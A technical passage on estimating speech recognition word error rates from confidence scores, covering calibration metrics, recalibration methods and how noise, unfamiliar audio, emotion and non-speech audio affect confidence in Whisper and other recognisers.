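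Qiu and colleagues tested the module on about 14,000 voice searches, where the recogniser's WER was 6.4%, and on 10,000 map queries containing rare names, read by a synthetic voice, where the WER was 14.0%. On the voice searches, the typical (root mean square) difference between estimated and actual WER for each utterance was 22.6 percentage points when the module estimated only word correctness, and 21.6 when it also estimated deletions. Training it to predict whether the whole utterance was correct reduced the difference further, to 21.3. On the map queries, the same two additions reduced it from 30.1 to 29.2.

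These gains are small, but the measure is a poor guide to the accuracy of an average over many utterances. Random errors in the estimates for single searches largely cancel out in an average, while a consistent bias remains. If every estimate were two points too low, removing that bias would reduce a typical difference of 21.3 points by only about 0.1. Yet two points is almost a third of a 6.4% WER. The results do not include the estimated and actual WER for each collection as a whole, which an evaluator with a large archive needs to compare. Short searches also do not test what happens when a recogniser skips a long passage of a call.

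One of their examples shows how deletions relate to the scores of neighbouring words. The speaker said "upsal at", part of an address in Philadelphia, and the recogniser wrote "absolut", apparently merging two words into one, which counts as a deletion and a substitution. The module trained only on word correctness gave "absolut" a score of 0.62, and the module trained on all three tasks gave it 0.24. The next word, "greene", was also wrong, but its score fell only from 0.95 with the first module to 0.92 with the second.

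The prediction for whole utterances avoids the need to multiply word scores. On the voice searches, it separated perfect transcripts from imperfect ones with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.77 for mean word confidence. The prediction is useful for choosing transcripts that need no correction, but it cannot replace an estimated error rate, because if 40 of 100 utterances contain mistakes, the total number of wrong words could be 40 or 400.

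*Proper Error Estimation and Calibration for Attention-Based Encoder-Decoder Models* (2024) studies recognisers such as Whisper, which write a transcript one token at a time, and argues that measuring calibration token by token does not suit speech recognition. Token-level checks can miss deletions. If a recogniser stops halfway through a call, every token it wrote may be correct and well calibrated even though half the words are missing. The paper proposes a calibration measure for whole sequences, a way to adjust the scores after training and a new training objective. In its experiments, these methods reduced sequence-level calibration error and improved the recogniser's performance on new data. However, a better-calibrated sequence score still does not give the number of wrong words.

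### Averaging over short and long utterances

WER pools errors over a whole collection, so its estimate should average confidence over all the words rather than over utterances. Suppose one utterance is a single word scored 0.60, and another has 49 words with a mean confidence of 0.96. Averaging the two utterances gives a confidence of 0.78 and an implied error rate of 22%. Pooling the words gives 0.40 + 1.96 = 2.36 expected errors in 50 words, or 4.7%. If only the mean confidence of each utterance is available, the evaluator can get the same pooled figure by weighting each mean by the number of output words in that utterance.

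That works only if the utterance score is an average over words. *Confidence Estimation for Attention-based Sequence-to-sequence Models for Speech Recognition* (2020) describes averaging over tokens instead, which gives more weight to words with more tokens. For example, in the output "yes refunded", "yes" is one token with a score of 0.99, and the three tokens of "refunded" score 0.95, 0.60 and 0.99. The average of the four token scores is 0.88, but averaging the tokens within each word first, and then the two words, gives 0.92.

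An estimate that includes deletions should sum the expected errors and the expected reference words separately across all utterances, then divide the total errors by the total reference words. This matters most for utterances that the recogniser leaves blank. They have no output words, so they don't affect mean confidence, even though every word spoken in them was deleted. With a deletion estimate, a blank utterance can still add its expected missing words to both totals.

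### Using a cut-off instead of an average

An evaluator who has some transcribed speech can estimate the error rate on new speech without treating confidence scores as probabilities. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced Average Thresholded Confidence, which uses the scores only to rank predictions. The evaluator chooses a cut-off so that the share of scores below it on the transcribed speech equals the known error rate there. The share of scores below the same cut-off on the new speech is the estimated error rate.

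Suppose a company has reference transcripts for old calls, and 80 of the recognizer's 1,000 output words on those calls are wrong. Exactly 80 of the 1,000 words have confidence scores below 0.72, so the company uses 0.72 as the cut-off. On new calls, 6,000 of 50,000 output words score below 0.72, so the estimated share of wrong words is 12%.

Some words below the cut-off may be correct, and some above it may be wrong. On the old calls, for example, 45 of the 80 words below the cut-off might be wrong and 35 correct, with another 35 wrong words above it. The two groups of 35 cancel out, so the number of words below the cut-off still equals the number of wrong words. The estimate for the new calls is right if they also have as many correct words below the cut-off as wrong words above it.

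Like AUC, the result depends only on the order of the scores. Mean confidence also depends on their values. If it was 0.970 on the old calls and 0.955 on the new ones, the new mean implies an error rate of 4.5%. Difference of confidences, a compromise that Garg and colleagues also tested, adds the fall in mean confidence to the known error rate, giving 8% + 1.5% = 9.5%. Without transcripts of the new calls, the company can't tell whether 4.5%, 9.5% or 12% is closest to the true rate.

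Garg and colleagues tested their method on classifying images and short texts rather than on transcription. In classification, each item gets exactly one prediction. The table gives the average difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, for some of their tests. Before estimating accuracy, they adjusted all the confidence scores using labelled data from the original source.

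| Test data | Mean confidence | Difference of confidences | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photos, natural changes | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet photos, artificial corruptions | 8.5 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Living things, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subgroups | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |
| Non-living things, new subgroups | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

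The cut-off gave the most accurate estimate in every row, but it was still off by 11 to 18 points when the images showed subgroups missing from the training data. Callers with an unfamiliar accent might pose a similar problem for a recogniser.

Transcription adds the problem of deletions, since a missing word has no score to compare with the cut-off. The evaluator could choose the cut-off to match the full WER on the old calls instead of the share of wrong output words, but this accounts for deletions only if they rise and fall with the number of low-scoring words. Also, if a service rounds its scores so coarsely that a tenth of all words share the same score, there may be no cut-off that closely matches the known error rate.

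### Why every estimate needs an assumption

Garg and colleagues prove that no method can estimate accuracy on every kind of new data, even with unlimited labelled data from the old source and unlimited unlabelled data from the new one. Determining the accuracy requires a further assumption that leaves only one possible relationship between the new inputs and their correct labels. For instance, a recogniser might write "card" whenever the last consonant is unclear. That would usually be right for a bank's callers but often wrong for a golf club's, who may be saying "cart", and the audio and confidence scores could be the same in both cases.

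They illustrate the result with two common assumptions that give different error rates for the same data. A version for word scores, with invented numbers, starts from 1,000 output words of transcribed old calls:

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 810 | 40 | 850 |
| Low score | 90 | 60 | 150 |

The error rate is 10%. On new calls without transcripts, 25% of the words have low scores instead of 15%.

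One possible assumption is that words with a given score are wrong as often in the new calls as in the old ones. Then 40% of the low-scoring words and 4.7% of the high-scoring words are wrong, and the error rate is 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 4.7% = 13.5%. Averaging confidence scores calibrated on old calls relies on this assumption. It would be reasonable if the new calls differed only in having more of the same kind of unclear speech.

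Alternatively, the recogniser may be making more errors, with the scores of correct words and of wrong words each distributed as before. Then 10% of correct words and 60% of wrong words have low scores. If the error rate is e, the share of words with low scores is 0.6e + 0.1(1 − e), which equals 25% only if e is 30%. The same scores therefore fit an error rate of 13.5% or 30%, depending on which assumption holds.

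Either assumption can fail. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, found that Whisper's scores stayed reasonably well calibrated in moderate noise but became overconfident in heavy noise, so the same high score meant a lower chance of being correct. Garg and colleagues show, in a simplified model, that the cut-off method recovers the true accuracy when only a misleading cue becomes more or less common, but overestimates accuracy if the range of the informative signal shrinks.

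A few transcripts would help the company tell whether the error rate is 13.5% or 30%, but more untranscribed calls would not. If the relationship between scores and errors hasn't changed, about 40 of 100 randomly chosen low-scoring words from the new calls should be wrong. If the error rate has risen to 30%, about 72 should be wrong.

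## Testing and correcting calibration

An evaluator can test calibration on a sample of recordings that have reference transcripts. If the confidence scores are too high or too low, the evaluator can use the same sample to correct the scores for recordings without transcripts. This correction, called recalibration, works only if scores and errors are related in the same way in both sets of recordings.

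### Comparing confidence with accuracy

The evaluator aligns each hypothesis with its reference transcript, as when computing WER, and labels each output word 1 if it matches the reference or 0 if it is a substitution or an insertion. Deleted words get no label because they have no confidence score to test.

Measured calibration also depends on the rules for comparing the recognizer's output with the reference. If "seven" counts as an error where the reference has "7", the confidence scores look more overconfident than they are.

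Next, the evaluator sorts the words into bins by confidence and compares each bin's mean confidence with its share of correct words. Here is an invented check set of 1,000 output words:

| Words | Mean confidence | Share correct | Correct words | Confidence minus share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 768 | +0.02 |
| 150 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 111 | +0.06 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 28 | −0.06 |
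| **1,000** | **0.929** | **0.907** | **907** | **+0.022** |

A reliability diagram plots the share of words that are correct in each bin against the bin's mean confidence. Perfectly calibrated scores lie on the diagonal, and overconfident ones lie below it. In the example, the two upper bins are overconfident and the lowest is underconfident. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the diagram does not show how many predictions each bin contains. One bin in the example holds 80% of the words, so the evaluator should print the counts beside the diagram.

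### Signed gap and expected calibration error

Let bin b contain n_b of the M output words, with mean confidence c_b and share correct a_b. The signed calibration gap is

G = Σ_b (n_b / M) × (c_b − a_b) = C − A,

where C is the overall mean confidence and A the overall share correct. In the example, G is 0.929 − 0.907 = +0.022, or 2.2 percentage points.

The signed gap is the bias in the estimated share of wrong words, with the sign reversed. The estimate is 1 − C, or 7.1%, and the true share is 1 − A, or 9.3%. Subtracting the true share from the estimate gives (1 − C) − (1 − A) = −G, so the estimate is 2.2 points too low.

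Expected calibration error (ECE) uses the absolute size of each difference:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / M) × |c_b − a_b| = 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.15 × 0.06 + 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.028.

ECE is 2.8 points, more than the signed gap, because underconfidence in the lowest bin adds to ECE but cancels some of the higher bins' overconfidence in the signed gap. Huo and colleagues note that taking the absolute value also removes the direction of the error. If the bins' shares of correct words had been 1.00, 0.86 and 0.44, ECE would still be 2.8 points, but only 4.9% of the words would be wrong, and the estimate of 7.1% would be too high. An evaluator who knows only the ECE can't tell whether to raise or lower the estimate.

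ECE also depends on the bins. Merging the two lower bins in the example reduces it from 2.8 to 2.2 points, while the signed gap stays the same. Chance also raises ECE, because random gaps add up across bins regardless of sign. Even perfectly calibrated scores would have an ECE of about one point on a check set like this one. Chance can move the signed gap in either direction, with a standard error of just under one point if errors are independent and more if they cluster.

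Most words have high scores, so ECE can be low even when rarer scores are badly calibrated. Jia and Van hamme therefore emphasise the maximum calibration error, the largest difference in any bin. When they averaged their recogniser's token probabilities within each word on clean audiobooks, ECE was 1.7% and the maximum calibration error was 17.9%. A badly calibrated bin with few words hardly affects ECE on the check set, but it can matter on noisier calls if more of their words fall in that bin.

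### Normalised cross-entropy

Normalised cross-entropy (NCE) measures how much better the scores predict the labels than the overall share correct does. NIST defines it as

NCE = (H + Σ_correct log₂ c + Σ_wrong log₂(1 − c)) / H,

where the sums run over correct and wrong words. With m correct words out of M,

H = −m log₂(m/M) − (M − m) log₂(1 − m/M).

If every word in the example has its bin's mean score, H is 446 bits, the two sums add up to −379 bits, and NCE is 0.15. A correct word scored 0.98 subtracts 0.03 bits from this total, while a wrong word with the same score subtracts 5.6. The 32 wrong words in the top bin account for nearly half of the −379 bits.

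A score of exactly 1 on a wrong word would carry an infinite penalty, so NIST's scoring program replaces 1 with 0.9999999, which still leaves a large penalty of 23 bits. If a service rounded the scores in the example to one decimal place, 0.98 would become 1.0 and NCE would fall from 0.15 to −1.06. A very low NCE can therefore result from a few confident mistakes or from rounding.

NCE depends on both calibration and discrimination. In the example, replacing each score with the share of words in its bin that are correct makes calibration perfect on these words, but raises NCE only to 0.18. NCE stays far below 1 because many correct and wrong words still have the same scores. Laptev and Ginsburg warn that NCE favours overconfident methods when WER is low. But inflating a given set of scores does not improve NCE, because the best value to report for each bin is its actual share of correct words,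 as NIST's tutorial explains.

### Fitting a correction

In *Calibration of Confidence Measures In Speech Recognition*, Yu, Li and Deng developed three methods for improving confidence scores when nobody can modify the recogniser. All three adjust the scores after the recogniser produces them, and two use neural networks. Simpler methods fit a function that turns each raw score into a corrected one.

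**Temperature scaling** fits one number, T. In its usual form, it divides the recogniser's raw token scores by T before applying softmax:

p(v) = exp(s(v)/T) / Σᵤ exp(s(u)/T).

A value above 1 spreads the probability more evenly and lowers the top probability. The evaluator chooses the T that makes the check-set labels most probable. This form requires the raw scores of all tokens, which hosted services rarely return. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* shows how to apply the method to a single score c, by treating "correct" and "incorrect" as the only two outcomes:

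corrected c = 1 / (1 + ((1 − c)/c)^(1/T)).

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) used this version on confidence that a language model stated in words. With T = 2, for example, a score of 0.80 becomes 0.67. A score of 0.50 stays the same for any value of T.

**Logistic scaling**, or Platt scaling, fits two numbers, a and b. It changes the log-odds of a score c, ln(c/(1 − c)), to a × ln(c/(1 − c)) + b and converts the result back to a probability. The constant b can move all the scores up or down, including a score of 0.50. Fitting b also makes the mean corrected score equal the share correct in the fitting data.

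**Isotonic regression** fits a series of steps that may rise but never fall. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes it as binning in which the data determine the bin edges. If 70% of 20 words scored 0.60 are right but only 60% of 20 words scored 0.65, the method merges the two groups and gives all 40 words a score of 0.65.

Fitting the three maps to the example gives these corrected scores:

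| | Raw | Temperature (T = 1.23) | Logistic (a = 0.79, b = 0.07) | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top bin | 0.98 | 0.959 | 0.959 | 0.960 |
| Middle bin | 0.80 | 0.755 | 0.762 | 0.740 |
| Lowest bin | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.517 | 0.560 |
| Mean confidence | 0.929 | 0.905 | 0.907 | 0.907 |
| ECE, points | 2.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Signed gap, points | +2.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Temperature scaling has a slightly lower ECE than logistic scaling but leaves a small bias in the mean, so logistic scaling is slightly better here for estimating an error rate. The zeros for isotonic regression only show that it reproduced the data used to fit it. A fair test needs other transcribed words, preferably from other calls, because words from one call share a speaker and a line.

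Older recognisers often used piecewise linear maps, which join several straight segments. *Confidence Estimation for Attention-based Sequence-to-sequence Models for Speech Recognition* tested such a map on a newer recogniser. Fitting it on separate LibriSpeech recordings raised the NCE of the recogniser's own word scores from −0.18 to 0.27 on the clearer test recordings.

The map also changed which scores had the higher NCE. On the harder recordings, mapping raised NCE from 0.14 to 0.20 for the recogniser's own scores and from 0.04 to 0.27 for those of a separately trained module. The module's scores contained more information about errors, but they were poorly calibrated before mapping.

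### How much transcribed speech a map needs

A map with few parameters needs less data, because every word is used to estimate each parameter. In the example, fitting T to 1,000 words gives 1.23, with a standard error of about 0.07 if errors are independent. Isotonic regression estimates the level of each step from only the words in that step. In the lowest bin, 56% of the 50 words are correct, with a standard error of seven percentage points. Reducing that to two points would take about 600 words in the bin. Since only 5% of words score that low, the check set would need about 12,000 words, or 80 minutes of speech at 150 words a minute.

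Guo and colleagues found that simple correction methods often work best. In their classification tests, temperature scaling did best overall on images and about as well as the other methods on documents. For one network that sorted images into 100 classes, ECE was 16.5% before correction. Fitting on 5,000 labelled images reduced it to 1.3% with temperature scaling, 2.7% with fixed bins and 5.0% with isotonic regression. A method with about 10,000 parameters raised it to 25.5% because it fitted accidental patterns in those images.

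Calibrating a recogniser may take more than one parameter. Jia and Van hamme left temperature scaling out of their comparison because they considered it unsuitable for scores that are overconfident in some places and underconfident in others. The example has a mild form of this problem, since no temperature can correct the lowest bin. Logistic scaling is reasonable for a small check set, and isotonic regression becomes more attractive as the set includes more wrong words.

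### Ranking words and ranking recordings

A map is monotone if a higher raw score never gets a lower corrected score. If the map always rises, the words keep the same ranking by confidence, so AUC does not change. The piecewise linear map above left AUC at 0.981 on the clearer recordings while NCE rose by 0.45. Isotonic regression can create ties because its steps are flat, but it never reverses the ranking of two words. Monotone recalibration therefore does not help a user find misrecognized words.

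Temperature scaling of the full set of token scores can change the order in which tokens rank by confidence, as Rabanser and Papernot (2025) explain in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* Suppose one token has a probability of 0.60 and a single rival has 0.40. Another token has 0.62, and 38 rivals have 0.01 each. With T = 2, the first token's probability becomes 0.55 and the second's 0.17, so their order reverses. Applying the same temperature to each token's original probability alone gives 0.55 and 0.56, which keeps the order. In their image tests, temperature scaling reduced ECE but hardly changed how well the scores separated right predictions from wrong ones.

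Recordings can change places under a map that keeps every word in order. Take two calls of 100 output words and apply the isotonic map from the example:

| | Words at 0.98 | Words at 0.80 | Words at 0.50 | Raw mean | Corrected mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call A | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0.884 | 0.880 |
| Call B | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0.890 | 0.850 |

Call B looks slightly better than call A on the raw scores, with an estimated 11.0% of words wrong against 11.6%. After correction the order reverses, and the estimates are 15% for call B and 12% for call A. This happens because the map lowers the middle scores, which are common in call B, and raises the low scores in call A. Only a straight-line map is certain to keep all recordings in order, because it changes every mean in the same way as the individual scores.

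An evaluator who ranks calls by mean confidence should recalibrate first, even though nobody will read the scores as probabilities. In *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026), a standard calibration procedure nearly removed the effect of utterance length on one recogniser's confidence scores, which would change any comparison between short and long utterances.

### When a map fails on other audio

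A calibration map records how often words with each score were correct in the audio used to fit it. Suppose new calls have twice as many wrong words for every correct one, but the scores of correct words and of wrong words are each distributed as before. AUC stays the same because it depends only on those two distributions. But the share of correct words falls from 0.96 to 0.92 in the top bin, from 0.74 to 0.59 in the middle bin and from 0.56 to 0.39 in the lowest. The raw scores give an estimate of 8.3% wrong words in the output and the corrected scores give 10.4%, but the true share is 17.0%.

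Jia and Van hamme measured a failure of this kind with their rank-based estimator. They trained it on LibriSpeech audiobooks, where the recogniser's WER was 4.6%, and also tested it on American English from Common Voice, where WER was 45.8%. They then retrained the estimator on 20,000 Common Voice utterances without changing the recogniser. The results are for words:

| Training audio | Test audio | ECE | AUC |
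|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | LibriSpeech | 0.35% | 0.90 |
| LibriSpeech | Common Voice | 18.6% | 0.78 |
| Common Voice | Common Voice | 2.3% | 0.89 |

On the unfamiliar audio, the estimator still separated correct words from wrong ones fairly well, but its average calibration error grew more than fiftyfold. Training on matching audio did not always fix this. A larger module that used the recogniser's internal state still had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 11.7% on Common Voice after retraining, down from 21.1%.

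Some maps do transfer to other recordings. *Confidence Estimation for Attention-based Sequence-to-sequence Models for Speech Recognition* applied a map fitted on LibriSpeech's harder recordings to newspaper articles read aloud. NCE for the recogniser's own scores was 0.23, slightly higher than the 0.20 on LibriSpeech's harder test recordings. Both sets were read speech with similar error rates (18.7% and 21.6%), which may explain why the map transferred. Conditions that change the relationship between confidence and accuracy are harder to handle, such as the heavy noise in which Huo and colleagues lowered the confidence of selected tokens.

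Untranscribed target audio can improve confidence scores before mapping. In *Improving Confidence Estimation on Out-of-Domain Data for End-to-End Speech Recognition*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) took a confidence module trained on audiobooks and added target recordings to its training data, using the recogniser's output in place of human transcripts. They also gave the module predictions from a language model trained on target text. After piecewise linear mapping, these additions reduced ECE from 3.4% to 1.9% on recorded talks and from 1.3% to 0.8% on telephone conversations. They still used transcribed development recordings to fit the mapping.

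### What the check set must share with the target audio

The safest check set is a random sample of the recordings whose errors the evaluator wants to estimate, because it has the right mixture of microphones, phone lines, background noise, speakers and topics. Transcripts of last year's calls, or of the calls that were easiest to transcribe, may have the wrong mixture. Selecting calls with low mean confidence would also distort the calibration map, because a word scored 0.90 may be wrong more often in a difficult call than in an easy one.

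The check set must also use the same recogniser version and decoding settings, the same formula for word scores and the same text rules. A change in training alone can alter calibration. *Confidence Estimation for Attention-based Sequence-to-sequence Models for Speech Recognition* describes a recogniser trained with and without label smoothing, a technique that discourages extreme probabilities. Removing label smoothing raised the NCE of token scores from −0.20 to 0.11 on the clearer recordings but lowered it from 0.13 to −0.13 on the harder ones. A company that updates its recogniser should therefore run the new version on the check set and fit the map again. This requires no new transcripts if the calls are still typical.

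A random sample may contain too few words from a small group of callers to test that group's confidence scores separately. To compare accents, the company needs enough transcribed speech for each one.

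## How closely confidence follows errors across recordings and conditions

For a single recogniser, mean confidence usually indicates which recordings contain more errors, at least when the audio quality is ordinary. It indicates much less reliably how many errors there are. The estimated error rate tends to be too low in heavy noise, on unfamiliar audio and in stretches without speech.

### Ranking recordings and finding wrong words

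Kuhn and colleagues used 90 English recordings, each three minutes long with about 466 words. For each of nine recognisers, they calculated the rank correlation between a recording's mean confidence and its WER. A correlation of −1 means that ranking the recordings from highest to lowest confidence also ranks them from lowest to highest WER, and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated.

They also tested how well low scores pick out wrong words. Precision is the share of flagged words that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong words that the threshold catches. F1 combines the two:

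F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is 1 for a perfect detector and low if either precision or recall is low. Precision, recall and F1 in the table are averages over transcripts, so the F1 column cannot be calculated exactly from the other two.

| Recogniser | Rank correlation, recordings | AUC, words | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | −0.88 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
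| Deepgram | −0.84 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| SpeechText.AI | −0.78 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Rev AI | −0.73 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Amazon | −0.64 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Speechmatics | −0.63 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Whisper | −0.61 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Google | −0.57 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| AssemblyAI | −0.42 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

If confidence and WER followed a bivariate normal distribution, then of two recordings picked at random, the one with higher confidence would have the lower WER 64% of the time at a correlation of −0.42 and 85% of the time at −0.88.

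Confidence can rank recordings well and still be poor at finding wrong words, because averaging over hundreds of words cancels much of the randomness in single scores. Imagine a recogniser that gives a score of 0.60 to half of its wrong words and to 5% of its correct ones, and 0.98 to all other words. Here are two recordings of 500 output words:

| | Recording A | Recording B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong words | 40 | 100 |
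| Wrong words scored 0.60 | 20 | 50 |
| Correct words scored 0.60 | 23 | 20 |
| Mean confidence | 0.947 | 0.927 |

Flagging the low scores in recording A catches half of the errors, but more than half of the flagged words are correct. F1 is 0.48, about what Kuhn and colleagues found. Mean confidence still puts the two recordings in the right order, because recording B has 70 low scores and recording A has only 43. If the scores are independent, chance would hide or reverse that difference in only about one in a thousand pairs of recordings. With 50-word recordings, it would do so in about one in five pairs, so mean confidence is much less useful for short calls.

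A good ranking does not make the estimate accurate. In the example, the share of wrong words rises from 8% to 20%, but the confidence-implied error rate rises only from 5.3% to 7.3%. In the tests by Kuhn and colleagues, one minus the mean confidence was below the measured WER for eight of the nine recognisers.

Confidence scores that separate right from wrong words well do not always follow WER closely across recordings. SpeechText.AI had almost the lowest AUC for words, yet its mean confidence followed WER across recordings more closely than that of Amazon, which had one of the two highest AUCs. One possible reason is that a recogniser can separate right from wrong words within each recording but score all words too high on some recordings, which makes its mean confidence less reliable for ranking recordings by WER.

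Kuhn and colleagues also asked 36 people to correct German transcripts from Whisper while the audio played once. The participants removed 47% of the errors without underlining, 48% when the program underlined words with low confidence, and 45% when it used a higher threshold and so underlined more words. These differences were not statistically significant. A company would therefore gain more from using confidence to choose which calls to check first than from using it to mark words within a call.

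### Background noise

Huo and colleagues tested an English-only version of Whisper on 400 recorded sentences, each mixed with noise at 29 levels. The noise had the average frequencies and rhythm of speech but contained no words. At +10 decibels (dB) the speech had ten times the power of the noise, at 0 dB the two were equal, and at −18 dB the noise had about 63 times the power of the speech.

Word error rate started to rise quickly below 0 dB, but calibration stayed about the same until somewhere between −5 and −10 dB. The table shows expected calibration error (ECE) and the share of all tokens that were wrong but had a confidence of at least 0.7. "After" means after the correction described below.

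| Speech relative to noise | ECE before | ECE after | Confident errors before | Confident errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 to +10 dB | 4.1% | 3.4% | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| 0 to +5 dB | 3.6% | 4.6% | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| −5 to 0 dB | 3.8% | 7.6% | 5.1% | 3.8% |
| −10 to −5 dB | 5.7% | 5.2% | 8.1% | 5.4% |
| −15 to −10 dB | 11.2% | 6.1% | 12.7% | 7.6% |
| −18 to −15 dB | 24.0% | 13.5% | 22.4% | 10.2% |

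Because the signed calibration gap cannot exceed ECE, mean confidence must have stayed within about four points of the share of correct tokens down to −5 dB. It therefore fell as errors increased, as an evaluator needs it to.

In heavier noise, confidence no longer fell fast enough to match the rise in errors. From −18 to −5 dB, 11.1% of tokens were confident errors, and tokens in the highest confidence bins were wrong more and more often. An error estimate based on mean confidence would be too low in this range, by up to 24 points in the worst noise.

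The correction uses two small neural networks. The first flags tokens that are probably wrong despite a high score, using the recogniser's probabilities, the token itself and a summary of the first three seconds of audio. The second sets a temperature for each flagged token, and the other tokens are unchanged. Between −18 and −5 dB, the correction reduced ECE from 8.6% to 3.6% and confident errors from 11.1% to 6.6%. Fitting one temperature for each noise level reduced ECE only to 8.2%, even though it required knowing how noisy each recording was.

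Between −5 and +5 dB, however, the correction made calibration worse, and from −5 to 0 dB it doubled ECE. Huo and colleagues had trained the networks only on heavy noise, and the method can lower scores but not raise them. The correction could therefore make error estimates less accurate for an archive of mostly moderately noisy recordings.

These results cover one model and one type of artificial noise, and are for tokens rather than words. Huo and colleagues also removed obvious hallucinations (text that nothing in the audio supports) before measuring confidence, so the figures exclude some of Whisper's worst failures.

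Noise can also make confidence less useful for choosing good transcripts. Fang, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Boosting ASR Robustness via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning with Audio-Text Semantic Rewards*, added random noise to LibriSpeech's harder recordings and examined the 100 utterances on which the smallest Whisper model was most confident. The noise reduced accuracy even on these. Adapting the recogniser to its own confident output then made the transcripts worse, because the method treated confident mistakes as correct.

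### Unfamiliar audio

Jia and Van hamme's estimator, which was well calibrated on audiobooks but not on other recordings, uses only information from beam search. For each token, it takes the token's score, its rank among all possible tokens at that step, the four highest scores at that step, the sum of the scores of all earlier tokens, and the sum of the scores of all later tokens. A network with one hidden layer turns these eight numbers into a probability that the token is correct.

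A separate version scores words, using the sum of the word's token scores, the worst rank among its tokens, the number of tokens, and the total scores before and after the word. Each version has only about 400 to 600 parameters. Neither needs the recogniser's internal state, so the same design works with several types of recogniser, although it must be trained separately for each.

On LibriSpeech audiobooks, the token version had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.30%, compared with 1.75% for the recogniser's own probabilities. The largest calibration error in any confidence bin fell from 20.0% to 4.5%.

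A low ECE on easy audio is weak evidence that a score follows errors. When Jia and Van hamme removed each word's own score from the inputs to the word version of the estimator, ECE stayed at 0.35% but AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.61. The estimator now barely separated right words from wrong ones, but it appeared just as well calibrated because the audiobooks contained so few errors.

On Common Voice, the full estimator's ECE was 18.6% for words and 9.5% for tokens. The probabilities from the recogniser, which was trained only on audiobooks, were worse, with an ECE of 23.8% for words. Normalised cross-entropy was negative for both word scores.

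The estimator had learned how scores and ranks relate to errors from recordings with few mistakes, but WER on the new recordings was nearly 50%. It was probably overconfident, which would make its estimated error rate too low.

Training the estimator on audio similar to the test recordings helps, though less with difficult speech. Jia and Van hamme adapted the recogniser to CHiME-6, a collection of dinner-party conversations, and trained the estimator on other recordings from the same collection. ECE for words was 10.8% with the recogniser's own probabilities and 3.4% with the estimator, which is still about ten times the figure for audiobooks.

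### Emotion and utterance length

Confidence also changes with how people speak. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* reports scores from two recognisers trained on audiobooks and tested on IEMOCAP, a collection of emotional conversations recorded in a laboratory. The Conformer, a modern neural recogniser, had a word error rate of 27.1%, while the recogniser from Kaldi, an older speech recognition toolkit, had a rate of 36.8%.

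The Conformer's scores averaged 0.97 for correct words and 0.87 for wrong ones. Its mean confidence therefore had to lie between these values whatever the mixture of right and wrong words, which limited the estimated error rate to between 3% and 13%. The true WER was at least twice as high. Kaldi's averages were further apart, at 0.95 and 0.70, so its estimate could range from 5% to 30%.

If these averages stay the same, a ten-point rise in the share of wrong words raises the Conformer's estimate by only one point and Kaldi's by 2.5 points.

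The next table compares emotions. The error rates appear to come from a third recogniser, so only their general pattern can be compared with the confidence scores. "Short" utterances have up to ten words and "long" ones have 30 or more.

| Emotion | WER | Conformer, short | Conformer, long | Kaldi, short | Kaldi, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 22.8% | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Sad | 29.5% | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
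| Neutral | 36.3% | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Happy | 38.9% | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Confidence partly followed the error rates. Angry speech had the lowest WER and, in short utterances, clearly the highest confidence. But WER varied by 16 points between emotions, while the Conformer's mean confidence for short utterances varied by only five points. Neutral speech was not the easiest to recognise, perhaps because so many neutral utterances were short.

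Utterance length had a large effect on errors. One recogniser in the thesis had a WER of 46.4% on utterances of up to ten words and 25.0% on the longest group. The Conformer's confidence rose with length by five points for both sad and neutral speech, but did not change for angry speech. If one set of calls is mostly brief replies and another is mostly long explanations, confidence will probably show which set has more errors but understate the difference.

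Calibration corrected the general level of Kaldi's scores but made them less responsive to errors. Afterwards, correct words averaged 0.62 and wrong words 0.53, so the estimated error rate had to lie between 38% and 47%, much closer to the WER of 36.8% than before. But a ten-point rise in the share of wrong words would now raise the estimate by less than one point, compared with 2.5 points before calibration. The thesis treats the smaller differences between emotions as a sign of more equal treatment, but they are a disadvantage for an evaluator who wants to measure real differences in accuracy.

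### Text produced without speech

Recorded calls contain pauses, hold music and background sounds, and a recogniser may transcribe these as words. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 sound files after removing those labelled as containing voices or music. They counted any output containing letters or numbers as a hallucination, and found hallucinations in 40.3% of the files. "Thank you" made up a quarter of these outputs and "thanks for watching" another tenth, probably because Whisper had learned from video subtitles.

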